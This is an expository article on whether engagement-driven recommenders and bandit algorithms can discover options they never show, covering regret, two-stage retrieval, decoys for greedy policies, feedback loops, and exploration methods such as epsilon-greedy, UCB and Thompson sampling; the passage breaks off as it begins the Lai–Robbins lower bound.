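# Whether engagement-driven learning systems can discover options they never show users

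## What does a system learn when engagement is its only evidence?

A recommender system is software that selects which items to show each person, such as the next video, the top post in a feed or the advertisement beside an article. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, trace the modern form to the 1990s, when research prototypes such as GroupLens collected readers' ratings of news items and recommended what like-minded readers had rated highly. Research has since shifted from systems that ask for ratings to systems that learn from engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, purchases or return visits. People can only engage with what they come across, and the recommender determines much of it.

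Take a feed that holds three videos, A, B and C, and shows one of them to each visitor. After six visits its log looks like this:

| Visit | Visitor | Video shown | Click |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | A | yes |
| 2 | Ben | B | no |
| 3 | Chloe | A | yes |
| 4 | Dev | A | no |
| 5 | Ema | B | yes |
| 6 | Farid | A | yes |

Video A drew a click on three of its four showings and B on one of two. The log has no row for C, so it is equally consistent with C being the best video in the collection and with C being the worst. If the feed keeps choosing only between A and B, the log will still have no information about C after ten thousand visits.

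### Bandit feedback and regret

Researchers model this situation as a multi-armed bandit. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) explains that the name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines that look identical but pay out differently. The options, or arms, are whatever the system could show or say, such as the three videos in this example, an article or a chatbot's reply. In each round, the system picks one option and receives a reward, which for a feed is some measure of engagement. A policy is the rule for picking an option based on what the system has recorded about the user and earlier rounds. Exploitation means picking the option that currently has the highest estimated reward, while exploration means picking an option partly to learn from the user's reaction.

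The log above records only the user's reaction to the chosen option, which Slivkins calls bandit feedback. He contrasts this with full feedback, where an investor who buys one stock can still look up how every other stock did. He also describes partial feedback, where a shop that sells an app at one price learns that the same customer would have bought it at any lower price. The system can't infer from Ana's click on A how she would have reacted to B or C.

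Supervised learning, the usual way to train an image classifier, works with full feedback. Every training case comes with the right answer, so the learner can check any answer it might have given, not only the one it gave. With six visitors and three videos, a supervised dataset would contain all eighteen possible reactions, while the log contains six. In *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (2021), Hron, Krauth and colleagues converted a supervised problem into one with partial feedback. They took Amazon reviews labeled with the correct product categories and gave their algorithms a reward of one for naming a correct category and zero otherwise. An algorithm that named a wrong category could learn that its guess was wrong, but not which category was right.

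Developers nevertheless often test recommenders as if the right answers were known. In *On the Value of Bandit Feedback for Offline Recommender System Evaluation*, Jeunen, Rohde and Vasile (2019) used a simulator to score six recommendation methods by how well each predicted an item that users had chosen without a recommendation. They then ran a simulated live test of the same methods and got a different ranking. For evaluation, they recommend logs in which each row records the user's state, the option shown, the reward, and the propensity, which is the probability with which the system showed that option to that user. If the rule behind the three-video feed excludes C, C's propensity is zero.

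Such a log does not record utility, meaning how good an option is for the user. Castells and Jannach define the formal task as finding a function that assigns a utility to every pair of user and item, then recommending the item with the highest value. In practice, systems need a proxy for utility. Early systems used ratings and later ones use views and purchases, but Castells and Jannach point out that a purchase does not mean the buyer liked the item. They add that a platform may include its own profit in the function. Engagement that fails to track utility is a separate problem from a lack of evidence about C, and a feed can have both.

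Bandit theory measures performance by regret, the reward lost in comparison with always showing the best option. Over T rounds, Slivkins defines it as

$$R(T) = \mu^{*}\cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the option that the system chose in round $t$, $\mu(a)$ is the average reward of option $a$, and $\mu^{*}$ is the highest average reward among the available options. Suppose the true click rates are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for C. Showing C six times would have earned 4.8 clicks on average. Four showings of A and two of B earn 3.2, so the regret is 1.6. The platform cannot do this sum, because the figure of 0.8 is nowhere in its records. On those records A is the best video. If the feed settles on A, regret rises by 0.2 in every later round. Regret of this kind is linear: it grows in proportion to time, and the loss per round never vanishes. Under sublinear regret the average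 loss per round shrinks towards zero, which is what bandit theorists usually want from an algorithm.

### How a large recommender narrows the choice

A platform with three videos could show each one a few hundred times to learn which gets the most engagement. A large platform cannot even compute a careful score for every item at every visit, let alone show every item. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), from ByteDance's e-commerce recommendation team, describes the usual arrangement, a cascade of models that has to finish within a few hundred milliseconds. A retrieval model picks thousands of candidates from a catalogue of roughly a billion items, or a few in every million. A scoring model that needs little compute cuts the thousands to hundreds, and one that needs more compute puts the hundreds in order.

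X offers a detailed public example. The company published the code of its For You feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and revised it in May. In the accompanying documentation, X (2026) divides the work as follows:

1. Retrieval gathers recent posts from accounts that the user follows, and searches the rest of the site for posts that resemble the user's history. For that search, one network turns the user's past engagement into a list of numbers and another does the same for each post. The search keeps the posts whose numbers match best.
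2. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts, and posts the user has already seen.
3. A ranking model predicts the probability of fifteen actions for each remaining post, among them a like, a reply, a share, a block and a report. The score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, with negative weights for actions such as blocking.
4. The feed shows the posts with the highest scores.

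The platform then logs what users did and trains its models on the log. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a YouTube retrieval model that treats the videos users clicked as the correct answers, trains on roughly 250 million examples a day, and continues training as new engagement arrives. This creates a feedback loop in which what the system shows users affects the log, and the log determines what the system retrieves later. People also reach videos from outside this loop, through search or a link from a friend, but an item that nobody reaches by any route adds no clicks to the training data.

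An item can therefore drop out at retrieval, before any ranking model has given it a score. For systems with two stages, Hron and colleagues split the regret of each round into two parts. Writing $\tilde a_t$ for the best option among the candidates that retrieval supplied,

$$\mu^{*}-\mu(a_t) = \big[\mu^{*}-\mu(\tilde a_t)\big] + \big[\mu(\tilde a_t)-\mu(a_t)\big].$$

The left bracket is the loss from retrieval and the right bracket is the loss from ranking. A perfect ranking model brings the ranking loss to zero but doesn't change the retrieval loss. In the Amazon experiments, retrieval loss made up most of the regret when few retrieval models supplied candidates. As the number of retrieval models and the candidate pool grew, ranking loss came to make up most of it.

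A year earlier, in *Exploration in two-stage recommender systems*, Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built a three-item example in which the loss at retrieval persists. One retrieval model can nominate only item 1, which has an average reward of 0.5. A second must choose between item 2, worth 0.25, and item 3, worth 0.75. The ranking model has had enough data to make its estimates accurate. Both retrieval models favour items about which they have little evidence, which is normally a sound way to explore. The second model therefore nominates item 2, but the ranking model shows item 1 instead. Because users never see item 2, the evidence about it stays thin, and the second model keeps nominating it in most rounds. The ranking model would show item 3, the best of the three, but seldom receives it, so regret grows linearly. The researchers acknowledge that such an extreme case may be rare in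 practice. The effect remained sizeable in simulations with less accurate ranking models, and it disappeared when the researchers passed the ranking model's estimates back to retrieval.

The YouTube paper provides some evidence from a working platform, which is harder to find. It compares a new retrieval model with the existing one, which had an output vocabulary of about ten million video identifiers for a corpus of billions of videos. The comparison counts how many different videos made up 95% of each model's impressions (an impression is one showing of one video). The new model's count was 2.6 times as high for long videos and 13.24 times as high for Shorts, YouTube's short-form videos. A live test then added the new model's candidates to the pool for one group, and an equal number of extra candidates from the best existing retrieval model for a comparison group. Views rose by 0.80% for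 long videos and 0.39% for Shorts relative to the comparison group. These gains are small, but since both groups received the same number of extra candidates, the most likely explanation is that the existing model had been leaving out videos that people would watch. The ratios do not measure how many of the site's billions of videos reach nobody.

Some platforms are abandoning the cascade of separate retrieval and ranking steps. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) describes OneRec, a single model that generates recommendations directly. Users still won't see an item if the model never generates its identifier.

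### Four meanings of "never shown"

A system has usually never shown most of its catalogue to a given user, and X's filters deliberately limit the feed to posts that user hasn't been shown. The system can still learn about these options from other people's logged reactions. How much it can learn this way depends partly on who those people are, which matters if past recommendations have influenced who is still around to react.

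Video C is in a worse position because the feed has never shown it to anyone, so the platform has no reactions to learn from. It does have the title, the images and the identity of the maker, and can compare these with videos that people did see. Three questions concern options like C: whether a system that always shows its best guess will miss them forever, how many trial showings the theory requires, and whether a platform that depends on engagement gains overall from those showings.

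Some options have never been *retrieved as candidates*. If engineers set the ranking model to try something unfamiliar in one visit out of twenty, it will choose from the pool it receives, and the propensity of everything outside that pool will remain zero. To reach those options, the system has to explore at the retrieval stage. The zero propensity also limits what anyone can estimate from old logs, since the standard methods require a propensity above zero.

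Finally, the option may not exist, because no one has filmed the video or the assistant has never composed the reply. Regret does not include this loss, because $\mu^{*}$ is the best average among the available options. If C did not exist, the same six visits would have a regret of 0.4, measured against A, and a feed that showed A from then on would add no more regret. On a video site, which options exist depends mainly on what creators choose to produce. The problem matters much more for a chat assistant, because its options are all the texts it could write and it has written very few of them.

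### The assumptions behind the guarantees

Proofs that an algorithm achieves sublinear regret need some account of where rewards come from. The standard account makes two assumptions.

*Stationary preferences* means that an option's average reward $\mu(a)$ is the same in every round, whatever the system has shown before. In a personalised system, the average may differ from one kind of user to another, but it stays fixed for each pairing of user and item. Hron and colleagues state this condition explicitly in their 2021 paper.

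*Independent feedback* means that earlier recommendations and other users' reactions don't affect how a user reacts. In Slivkins's news-site example, each visitor is a random draw from a fixed population, and the chance of a click depends only on the headline the site displays.

Under these assumptions, each showing of an option is a new measurement of the same quantity, so the likely error in the average shrinks at a known rate. For rewards between 0 and 1, Slivkins shows that after N showings the observed average lies within $\sqrt{2\log T/N}$ of the true one, with probability at least $1-2/T^{4}$. Over 10,000 rounds, 1,000 showings of video A would estimate its click rate to within about 0.14, and 4,000 showings would halve that margin. The formula gives no margin for video C, because N is zero.

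## Can a system that always shows its best guess miss the best option forever?

Showing video C a few times would let the feed estimate its click rate, but it would not guarantee that the feed ends up with the best video.

A greedy policy always shows the option with the highest current estimate. A feed that shows the posts with the highest predicted engagement follows this policy. Suppose the feed has two new videos with true click rates of 0.6 and 0.5. It shows each to one visitor, and from then on shows whichever has the higher observed rate. The better video gets no click from its first visitor with probability 0.4, and the worse one gets a click with probability 0.5, so both happen with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. In that case, the better video has an observed rate of zero. The worse one already has a click, so its observed rate can never fall to zero, and the feed never shows the better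 video again.

In that case the feed loses 0.1 clicks per round. Expected regret is therefore at least 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 per round forever, or 20,000 clicks over a million visits. The true figure is higher because the feed can fail in other ways. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, neither video gets a click at first. If the feed breaks ties at random, the first video to get a click is then shown in every later round, and this is the worse video with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.6), or about 0.45. That brings the probability of permanent failure to at least 0.29. More traffic does not help, since none of it goes to the better video.

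### Decoys

Recommenders usually estimate a video's appeal partly from reactions to other videos, so a system might still discover its mistake without showing the better video again. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when this happens. In their model, the system starts with a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ of possible reward functions. Each function $f$ assigns an average reward $f(a)$ to every option $a$, and one function in the set, $f^*$, gives the true averages. In each round, the system uses least squares to find the function in $\mathcal{F}$ that best fits the rewards so far, then shows the option with the highest average reward under that function.

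A problem is *self-identifiable* if learning the exact average reward of any inferior option is enough to prove that the option is inferior. Suppose the feed knows that the click rates of its two videos add up to 1.1. If it learns that one video has a rate of 0.5, it can work out that the other has a rate of 0.6 and that the first is therefore inferior.

A *decoy* is a false reward function $f_{\text{dec}}$ whose best option, $a_{\text{dec}}$, is really inferior but has the same average reward under both functions:

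$$f_{\text{dec}}(a_{\text{dec}}) = f^*(a_{\text{dec}}) < f^*(a^*),$$

where $a^*$ is the truly best option. If the feed knows of no link between the two click rates, one decoy assigns 0.4 to the better video and 0.5 to the worse. A feed that believes this shows the worse video, which draws clicks at a rate of 0.5, exactly as the feed predicted. Nothing in the log contradicts the false belief about the other video. A problem is self-identifiable if and only if it has no decoy.

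The main theorem for options without user features has two parts. Let $K$ be the number of options, $T_0$ the number of initial showings, and $\Gamma(f)$ the smallest non-zero difference, on any option, between $f$ and another function in $\mathcal{F}$.

- If the problem is self-identifiable, the greedy policy has expected regret of at most $T_0 + (K/\Gamma(f^*))^2\cdot O(\log t)$ by round $t$, whatever the initial data. This is sublinear.
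- If a decoy exists and the initial data consist of one showing of each option, then with some probability $p_{\text{dec}}>0$ the greedy policy shows $a_{\text{dec}}$ in every later round. Expected regret is then at least $(t-T_0)\cdot p_{\text{dec}}\cdot\big(f^*(a^*)-f^*(a_{\text{dec}})\big)$, which is linear.

The first half holds because the system learns an inferior option's average reward by showing that option repeatedly. Once the observed average is accurate enough to leave only one possible value in $\mathcal{F}$, self-identifiability rules the option out.

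For the second half, Slivkins and colleagues construct two events that together keep the policy on the worse option. Their rewards are noisy, as watch time might be, so a single reward can land close to any value. Suppose the two videos have true averages of 0.6 and 0.5, and the system knows only that each average is a multiple of 0.1 and that the two differ. The decoy again assigns 0.4 to the better video, and $\Gamma(f_{\text{dec}})$ is 0.1. The first event is that the better video's only reward lands within 0.05 of 0.4, and the second is that the worse video's running average stays within 0.05 of 0.5 in every later round. When both occur, the decoy fits the data better than any other function in $\mathcal{F}$, so the system keeps showing the worse video. The events concern different videos and are independent, and each has a positive probability.

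That probability may be very small, as Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge. Their theorem guarantees only that it is at least $e^{-O(K/\Gamma^2(f_{\text{dec}}))}$. In the example, $K/\Gamma^2$ is 200, so if the unspecified constant were one, the guarantee would be $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$. The actual probability can be far higher, as it was with the two click rates. The theorem proves that the greedy policy can get stuck forever, but its bound is a poor estimate of how often that happens.

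The greedy policy succeeds only on self-identifiable problems, which are easy for almost any sensible method. On these problems, any algorithm achieves sublinear regret if it stops showing options that its data already show to be inferior.

### How common are decoys?

Slivkins and colleagues went through the reward structures that bandit researchers study most, and found decoys for almost all instances of three of them.

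*Linear bandits* describe each option by a list of features and assume that the average reward is a weighted sum of them. Take two features, each coded +1 or −1, for whether a clip has music and whether it has captions, and let the true weights be 0.5 and 0.2. A clip with both has an average reward of 0.7, and a clip with music but no captions has 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Suppose the system estimates the weights as 0.2 and −0.1. It predicts 0.1 for the clip with both and 0.3 for the clip with music alone, so it shows music without captions and gets an average reward of 0.3, as predicted. The general proof likewise reverses the sign of the weakest feature's weight and adjusts the other weights to match.

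In *Lipschitz bandits*, the only assumption is that similar options have similar rewards, with a known limit on how fast rewards can change between options. Almost any inferior option can then be the centre of a decoy, a set of rewards in which that option keeps its true reward and the rewards of all other options fall with distance from it.

In *polynomial bandits*, the options are points on a line, such as the possible lengths of an advertisement, and rewards follow a polynomial curve. Here the decoy is the true curve moved one step sideways and lowered until its peak touches the original. A system misled by this decoy may lose so little that few platforms would notice. For example, if rewards fall off as the square of the distance from the best length and neighboring lengths are 0.1 apart, the system loses 0.01 per round, although its regret still grows linearly.

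The "almost all" result applies to versions of these problems with a finite grid of options and possible reward functions, and it excludes cases such as weights at the edge of the permitted range. Another theorem allows infinitely many reward functions but still requires finitely many options.

### When each user acts on past reviews

Much stronger bounds on the probability of failure exist when no structure links the options. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) model customers who arrive one at a time, see every earlier outcome and choose between two products. Each choice adds a new outcome to the record, and nobody tries a product for the sake of later customers. If everyone picks the product with the higher average so far, their choices are exactly those of a greedy policy.

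The record starts with $N_0$ outcomes for each product. With one outcome each, a single piece of bad luck can sink the better product. With ten, it would seem safe, since a product that succeeds 60% of the time fails ten times in a row with a probability of only about 0.0001. But the better product doesn't need ten failures to lose its place. Writing Δ for the difference between the two success rates, Banihashem and colleagues prove that all later customers avoid the better product with probability at least of order

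$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_0}}\; e^{-O(N_0\Delta^2)}.$$

If Δ is small compared with $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, the exponential factor has little effect, and quadrupling the initial data only halves the bound. The proof again combines two events. First, the better product's initial average falls somewhat below the worse product's true rate, which can easily happen by chance when the rates are close. Second, the worse product's running average stays above that level forever, which has a probability of order $1/\sqrt{N_0}$. The exponential factor dominates when $N_0$ is well above $1/\Delta^2$. Ignoring constants that the theorem does not specify, $1/\Delta^2$ is 100 outcomes per product for a difference of 0.1 and 10,000 for a difference of 0.01.

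Some real customers judge a product to be better or worse than its average outcome. Banihashem and colleagues let each customer value a product anywhere within $\sqrt{\eta/n}$ of its average, where $n$ is the number of outcomes on record and η limits how optimistic or pessimistic customers can be. For any fixed η, the probability of failure stays above some positive level however many customers arrive. If all customers are pessimists, the crowd is about as likely to fail as one that follows the averages. Even a small fraction of optimists helps a great deal, because they are more willing to try the product with fewer outcomes, and their results correct the record for everyone else. Some standard exploration algorithms apply the same idea with much stronger optimism.

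The researchers simulated crowds of 1,000 customers choosing between two products, with success rates of 0.55 and 0.45 and then 0.51 and 0.49, and ran each crowd 1,000 times. Failure rates were significant and rose as customers became less optimistic. More optimistic crowds failed less often, but still failed at times over 10,000 rounds. Adding products can make failure more likely. With one best product and several worse ones of equal quality, the proven bound on the chance of failure grows in proportion to the number of worse products, up to one half, because the crowd can get stuck on any of them.

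Banihashem and colleagues also show a result that applies directly to video C, which starts with no showings. Suppose the true click rates of A and C are drawn from a distribution that people know, and they initially expect A's rate to be 0.1 higher than C's. Each person watches whichever video looks better given the record so far. Then, with probability at least 0.1, nobody ever watches C.

A's expected lead over C starts at 0.1. Each reaction may move it up or down, but these movements average zero. People turn to C only if the lead falls to zero or below. Because the lead can never exceed 1 and its average must remain 0.1, it stays positive in at least 10% of cases, and in those cases people never turn to C. This holds even if reactions to A carry information about C. In some of those cases C is worse, and people lose nothing by ignoring it. But if the beliefs leave some chance that C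 is excellent whatever A's rate is, expected regret grows linearly.

### When differences between users replace exploration

The examples so far treat all visitors alike, but a personalised system has some information about each visitor before it chooses what to show. Bandit theorists call this information the context. If contexts vary enough, a greedy policy can learn to choose well without deliberately experimenting.

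Return to the clips with music and captions, where the system wrongly believes that the weights are 0.2 and −0.1. Suppose captions matter less to visitors who watch with the sound on, so that for them the second feature of a clip without captions is −0.5 instead of −1. The system still shows everyone music without captions. Its average reward is 0.3 from the first group and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from visitors with the sound on. Writing $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the weights, the log now supplies two equations,

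$$w_1 - w_2 = 0.3, \qquad w_1 - 0.5\,w_2 = 0.4,$$

and their only solution is the true pair, 0.5 and 0.2. The false weights predicted 0.25 for visitors with the sound on, so the data refute them. The system then discovers that captions help, although it has never shown a clip that has both music and captions.

Slivkins and colleagues prove more generally that every linear contextual problem is self-identifiable if the features of each option vary independently and in enough directions to determine all the weights. Even tiny variations are enough, but the smaller they are, the longer learning takes.

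*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) bounds the greedy policy's regret when an adversary chooses the features and random noise of size σ is then added to them. If all options share one set of weights, the greedy policy needs no initial data, and with high probability its regret over T rounds is at most of order $\sqrt{Td}/\sigma^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features. Halving the noise quadruples the bound. If each option has its own weights, the policy needs a few initial observations of every option. So if the system can learn about video C only from reactions to C, variety among visitors is not enough to ensure that it discovers C.

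Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, reach a similar conclusion for two options. Under a condition they call covariate diversity, a greedy policy's regret grows at the slowest achievable rate. They point to clinical trials, where exploration may be costly or unethical, and argue that standard algorithms may explore more than they need to. *Structured Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) extends the smoothed analysis to cases where the weights have a known structure, and again finds sublinear regret for a simple greedy algorithm.

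These results are reassuring for a platform with a varied audience, but they depend heavily on the linear model and require variation in every feature that matters. Suppose a catalogue has one opera recording and no other video with operatic features. If the system underrates opera, it never shows the recording, and reactions to cookery videos cannot correct the mistake, however varied they are. Slivkins and colleagues construct decoys of this kind for linear problems. Decoys are also typical in contextual problems with only a Lipschitz assumption, because a reaction to one option provides little information about options far from it. Slivkins and colleagues also note that in large-scale experiments, greedy policies have done well in some settings, while exploration has proved necessary in others.

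### When many options are nearly as good as the best

A greedy policy can also do well when the catalogue contains many good options. Banihashem and colleagues cite work by Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020) and others showing sublinear regret in several such settings. In one, there are far more than $\sqrt{T}$ options, and their average rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

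For example, over 10,000 rounds $\sqrt{T}$ is 100, and a catalogue of 1,000 videos is well above that. About 50 of those videos have click rates above 0.95. The system may drop some of them after bad luck early on, but it would have to drop nearly all of them before the loss became serious. When a mediocre video's average falls, the system moves on to another, and it is likely to settle eventually on a very good one whose average stays high. With so many good videos, the system can do without exploration because it does not need to return to any particular video it has dropped.

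The policy may still never find the single best video. Its regret is low because the videos it does show are almost as good, so sublinear regret is weaker evidence of discovery than it first appears. Whether a real catalogue has such close substitutes depends on what the user wants. A football fan probably has hundreds of near-best highlights to choose from, while someone repairing an old boiler may have only one useful video.

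### Recommenders trained on their own output

In the bandit models, an option that the system stops showing keeps its last observed average. Recommenders, however, often treat missing engagement as a sign of dislike, which can lower the estimate. *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a machine-learning researcher looking for papers to cite. She comes across 90% of the relevant papers in her own field and 60% of those in physics, and would cite 80% of what she sees in either. She therefore cites 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the relevant machine-learning papers and 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the relevant physics papers. A model trained directly on these data estimates that physics is less relevant to her.

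The next recommendations can then widen the gap. Gupta and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model where papers fall into a finite number of categories, these feedback loops arise and worsen faster for items that users seldom encounter. They also cite simulations by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in which loops amplified the advantage of popular items and made users' behaviour more alike. Another paper they cite, by Jiang and colleagues (2019), shows that loops can create echo chambers and filter bubbles. Jiang and colleagues allow users' interests to shift with what they see, but the failures of greedy policies described above occur even when preferences do not change.

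Khenissi, Boujelbene and Nasraoui (2020), in *Theoretical Modeling of the Iterative Properties of User Discovery*, ask how many new kinds of item a user meets as the loop continues. They sort items into groups such as film genres, and define a user's blind spot as the relevant groups that the user has not yet seen. Their theory makes three assumptions:

- Users meet new groups only through the recommender.
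- Users rate everything they see, and the recommender bases its next choices on those ratings.
- The recommender ranks groups higher the closer they are to groups the user has already seen.

Once a user has seen more groups than fit in one list of recommendations, the model predicts no further discovery, because under the third assumption familiar groups fill every place on the list. Khenissi and colleagues tested whether real recommenders rank familiar groups above unfamiliar ones, using MovieLens, a public dataset with a million film ratings from 6,040 users. A standard recommendation model predicted an average rating of 3.13 for films in genres the user had seen and 3.00 for films in unseen genres. The difference is statistically significant, but it does not mean that every film from a familiar genre outranks every film from an unfamiliar one.

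The researchers then simulated the whole loop. An algorithm filled in the missing MovieLens ratings, and they treated the completed table as the users' true opinions. In each iteration, they trained a recommender, showed each user ten films and added the users' ratings to the data. The number of genres a user had seen barely rose, even when users rated only some of the films they saw. The result suggests that the model's prediction can hold even when its assumptions are only approximately met, although the "true" opinions were an algorithm's guesses.

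When Khenissi and colleagues filled part of each list with random films, the blind spot shrank. Average discovery per iteration still stayed below their theoretical limit, so they concluded that simple random exploration was not enough. The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because even a recommender that showed every genre immediately would have stayed below the limit. With ten films per list and 95% confidence, their formula allows about 150 new genres in total, and MovieLens has only 18.

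## How much exploration do the regret bounds demand?

Random showings give every video on a feed's list a chance, but most of those showings go to videos worse than the current leader. The statistician Herbert Robbins proved in 1952 that a system can keep exploring forever while the share of rounds it spends exploring shrinks to zero. In his rule for two options, described in the National Academy of Sciences' *Herbert Robbins* (2024), the system chooses the option with the higher average so far, except at a sparse set of times fixed in advance, when it must choose the one it has tried less often.

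Suppose the feed has two videos with click rates of 0.6 and 0.5, and the forced visits are numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Only 1,000 of the first million visits are forced, or 0.1%. Because the forced visits never stop, the system keeps showing both videos, and each video's average converges on its true click rate. The loss per visit therefore tends to zero.

This is forced exploration, meaning that the rule guarantees the showings whatever the current estimates are. Lai and Robbins (1985) point out in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* that the best schedule depends on the click rates, which are unknown in advance. Later algorithms handle this in different ways.

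### Exploring on a schedule

*Explore-then-commit* moves all the forced showings to the start:

1. Show each of the K options N times.
2. Compute the average reward of each option.
3. Show the option with the highest average in every remaining round.

If N is small, the system may well commit to the wrong option. If N is large, it wastes showings on worse options. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, combine both costs in one bound. Scaled to clicks, for two videos whose click rates differ by Δ, the bound is

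$$R(T) \le N\Delta + T\Delta\, e^{-N\Delta^{2}}.$$

The first term is the expected number of clicks lost by showing the worse video N times. The second is the expected number lost by showing it in all later rounds, multiplied by an upper limit on the probability of committing to it. With Δ = 0.1 and a million visits, the bound is about 36,800 lost clicks for N = 100, about 102 for N = 920, and 1,000 for N = 10,000.

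Choosing N = 920 requires knowing in advance that the rates differ by 0.1. If they were 0.51 and 0.50, an N of 920 would make the feed commit to the worse video about a third of the time, losing about 10,000 clicks each time. To cover every possible difference, Slivkins sets N to about $(T/K)^{2/3}(\log T)^{1/3}$, which keeps expected regret to at most order $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$. This bound is sublinear, though the feed performs poorly during a long exploration phase.

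After committing to one video, the feed gives every other video a propensity of zero. Explore-then-commit can therefore miss the best option forever, as a greedy policy can, but a large enough N makes this unlikely. The algorithm also needs to know T in advance, but a feed has no planned last visit. One remedy is to restart the algorithm in phases, each twice as long as the one before. Slivkins notes that this preserves the regret rate but is not very practical, because each restart discards everything the system has learned.

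*Epsilon-greedy* spreads exploration over time. In each round, the system shows a random option with probability ε, and otherwise the option with the highest average so far. If ε is fixed, regret per round settles at

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{K}\sum_{a}\Delta(a),$$

where Δ(a) is the gap between the best average reward and that of option $a$. A two-video feed that explores in one visit out of twenty loses 0.05/2 × 0.1 = 0.0025 clicks per visit, or 2,500 in every million visits.

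That regret is linear, as it is for the greedy policy, but the two feeds lose clicks for different reasons. The greedy feed loses at least 0.029 clicks per visit on average because it sometimes drops the better video permanently. The epsilon-greedy feed finds the better video but keeps testing the worse one at the same rate long after the answer is clear. If a platform cares mainly about discovery, a fixed ε is enough, though it lowers expected clicks in every round.

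Letting ε decrease over time makes regret sublinear. Slivkins uses $\varepsilon_t = t^{-1/3}(K\log t)^{1/3}$, which matches the rate of explore-then-commit without requiring T in advance. Lattimore and Szepesvári describe a faster schedule, with ε proportional to 1/t, under which regret grows only with the logarithm of T. The sum of 1/t has no upper limit, so the number of times each option is shown still grows without limit. But setting this schedule requires knowing the smallest gap between the best option and any other, which is rarely known.

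Both algorithms also divide exploration evenly, so a video with one click in 1,000 showings gets as many further trials as one only slightly behind the leader. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) notes that with ε of order $T^{-1/3}$, regret grows as $T^{2/3}$ even on easy problems, where the best option is far ahead.

### Exploring because of uncertainty

An *upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithm has no schedule. It gives each option a score made up of the option's average reward and a margin for error:

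$$\mathrm{UCB}_t(a)=\bar\mu_t(a)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n_t(a)}},$$

where $\bar\mu_t(a)$ is the average so far and $n_t(a)$ is the number of showings. The score is roughly the highest average reward that is still plausible given the data. In each round, the system shows the option with the highest score, which may be there because its average is high or because the system has little data on it.

Suppose the feed is set up for a million visits. It has shown the better video 10,000 times, with an average of 0.6, and the worse one 900 times, with an average of 0.5. Their scores are 0.653 and 0.675, so the feed shows the worse video. If that video's average stays at 0.5, its score falls below 0.653 after about 290 more showings, and the feed returns to the better one. Showing the better video then shrinks its own margin until the feed switches to the worse video again. If both averages stay the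 same, the feed will have shown the worse video about 2,500 times by the end of the million visits and lost about 250 clicks, a tenth of what it would lose with ε fixed at 0.05.

Early bad luck does much less damage under UCB than under a greedy policy. A better video that gets no click from its first visitor has an average of zero, but its margin is above 5, so the feed soon shows it again. Lattimore and Szepesvári give an infinite score to any option that has never been shown, so UCB must show video C at least once if it is on the list.

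Slivkins's proof that UCB works assumes that every true average lies within its margin, which happens with high probability. The best option's score is then at least $\mu^*$. The system shows an inferior option $a$ only if its score is at least as high, and that score is at most $\mu(a)$ plus twice the margin. It follows that

$$\Delta(a)\le 2\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n_t(a)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n_t(a)\le\frac{8\log T}{\Delta(a)^{2}}.$$

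For a gap of 0.1 and a million visits, this limits the worse video to about 11,000 showings. Each showing adds Δ(a) to the regret, so total regret is at most of order $\log T\sum 1/\Delta(a)$, where the sum runs over the inferior options. This bound becomes very large when a gap is tiny, but then each wrong choice adds very little regret. Slivkins uses this to derive a second bound of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ that holds for any gaps. Ignoring constants, logarithms and K, the second bound is 1,000 for a million rounds, compared with 10,000 for the $T^{2/3}$ rate. Both bounds require independent feedback, and UCB can fail if past recommendations affect who visits next.

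Lattimore and Szepesvári compared UCB with explore-then-commit in a simulation with two options and 1,000 rounds. Explore-then-commit did slightly better when they used the true gap between the options' average rewards to decide how long it should explore. Without that knowledge, it usually did no better than UCB.

*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 with medical trials in mind, explores by making random draws from the system's beliefs. For a feed that counts clicks, it works as follows:

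1. Start with a probability distribution over each video's possible click rates, for example one that treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely.
2. At each visit, draw one click rate at random from each video's distribution.
3. Show the video with the highest draw, then update its distribution according to whether the visitor clicked.

In the log, A has three clicks from four showings, B has one from two, and C has never been shown. If the feed started by treating all click rates as equally likely, a greedy policy would show A next, while Thompson sampling would show A with probability 0.52, B with probability 0.20, and C with probability 0.28. C is more likely to be shown than B because the log contains no evidence against a very high click rate for C. As evidence accumulates, the sampled click rates cluster around the true ones, and the feed explores less.

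*Can large language models explore in-context?* reports that Thompson sampling has regret of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ in the worst case and $(K/\Delta)\log T$ when every inferior option has a gap of $\Delta$. UCB achieves the same rates. Neither algorithm forces exploration, except that UCB starts by showing each video once, but both tend to return to a video as long as the data leave a reasonable chance that it is the best.

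### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

UCB's 2,500 showings of the worse video are more than the theory strictly requires. Lai and Robbins worked out how few showings an algorithm can make without failing on some other problem. Their theorem covers algorithms that do well whatever the true rewards are, in the sense that regret always grows more slowly than any positive power of T. For such an algorithm, the expected number of showings of an inferior option $a$ satisfies

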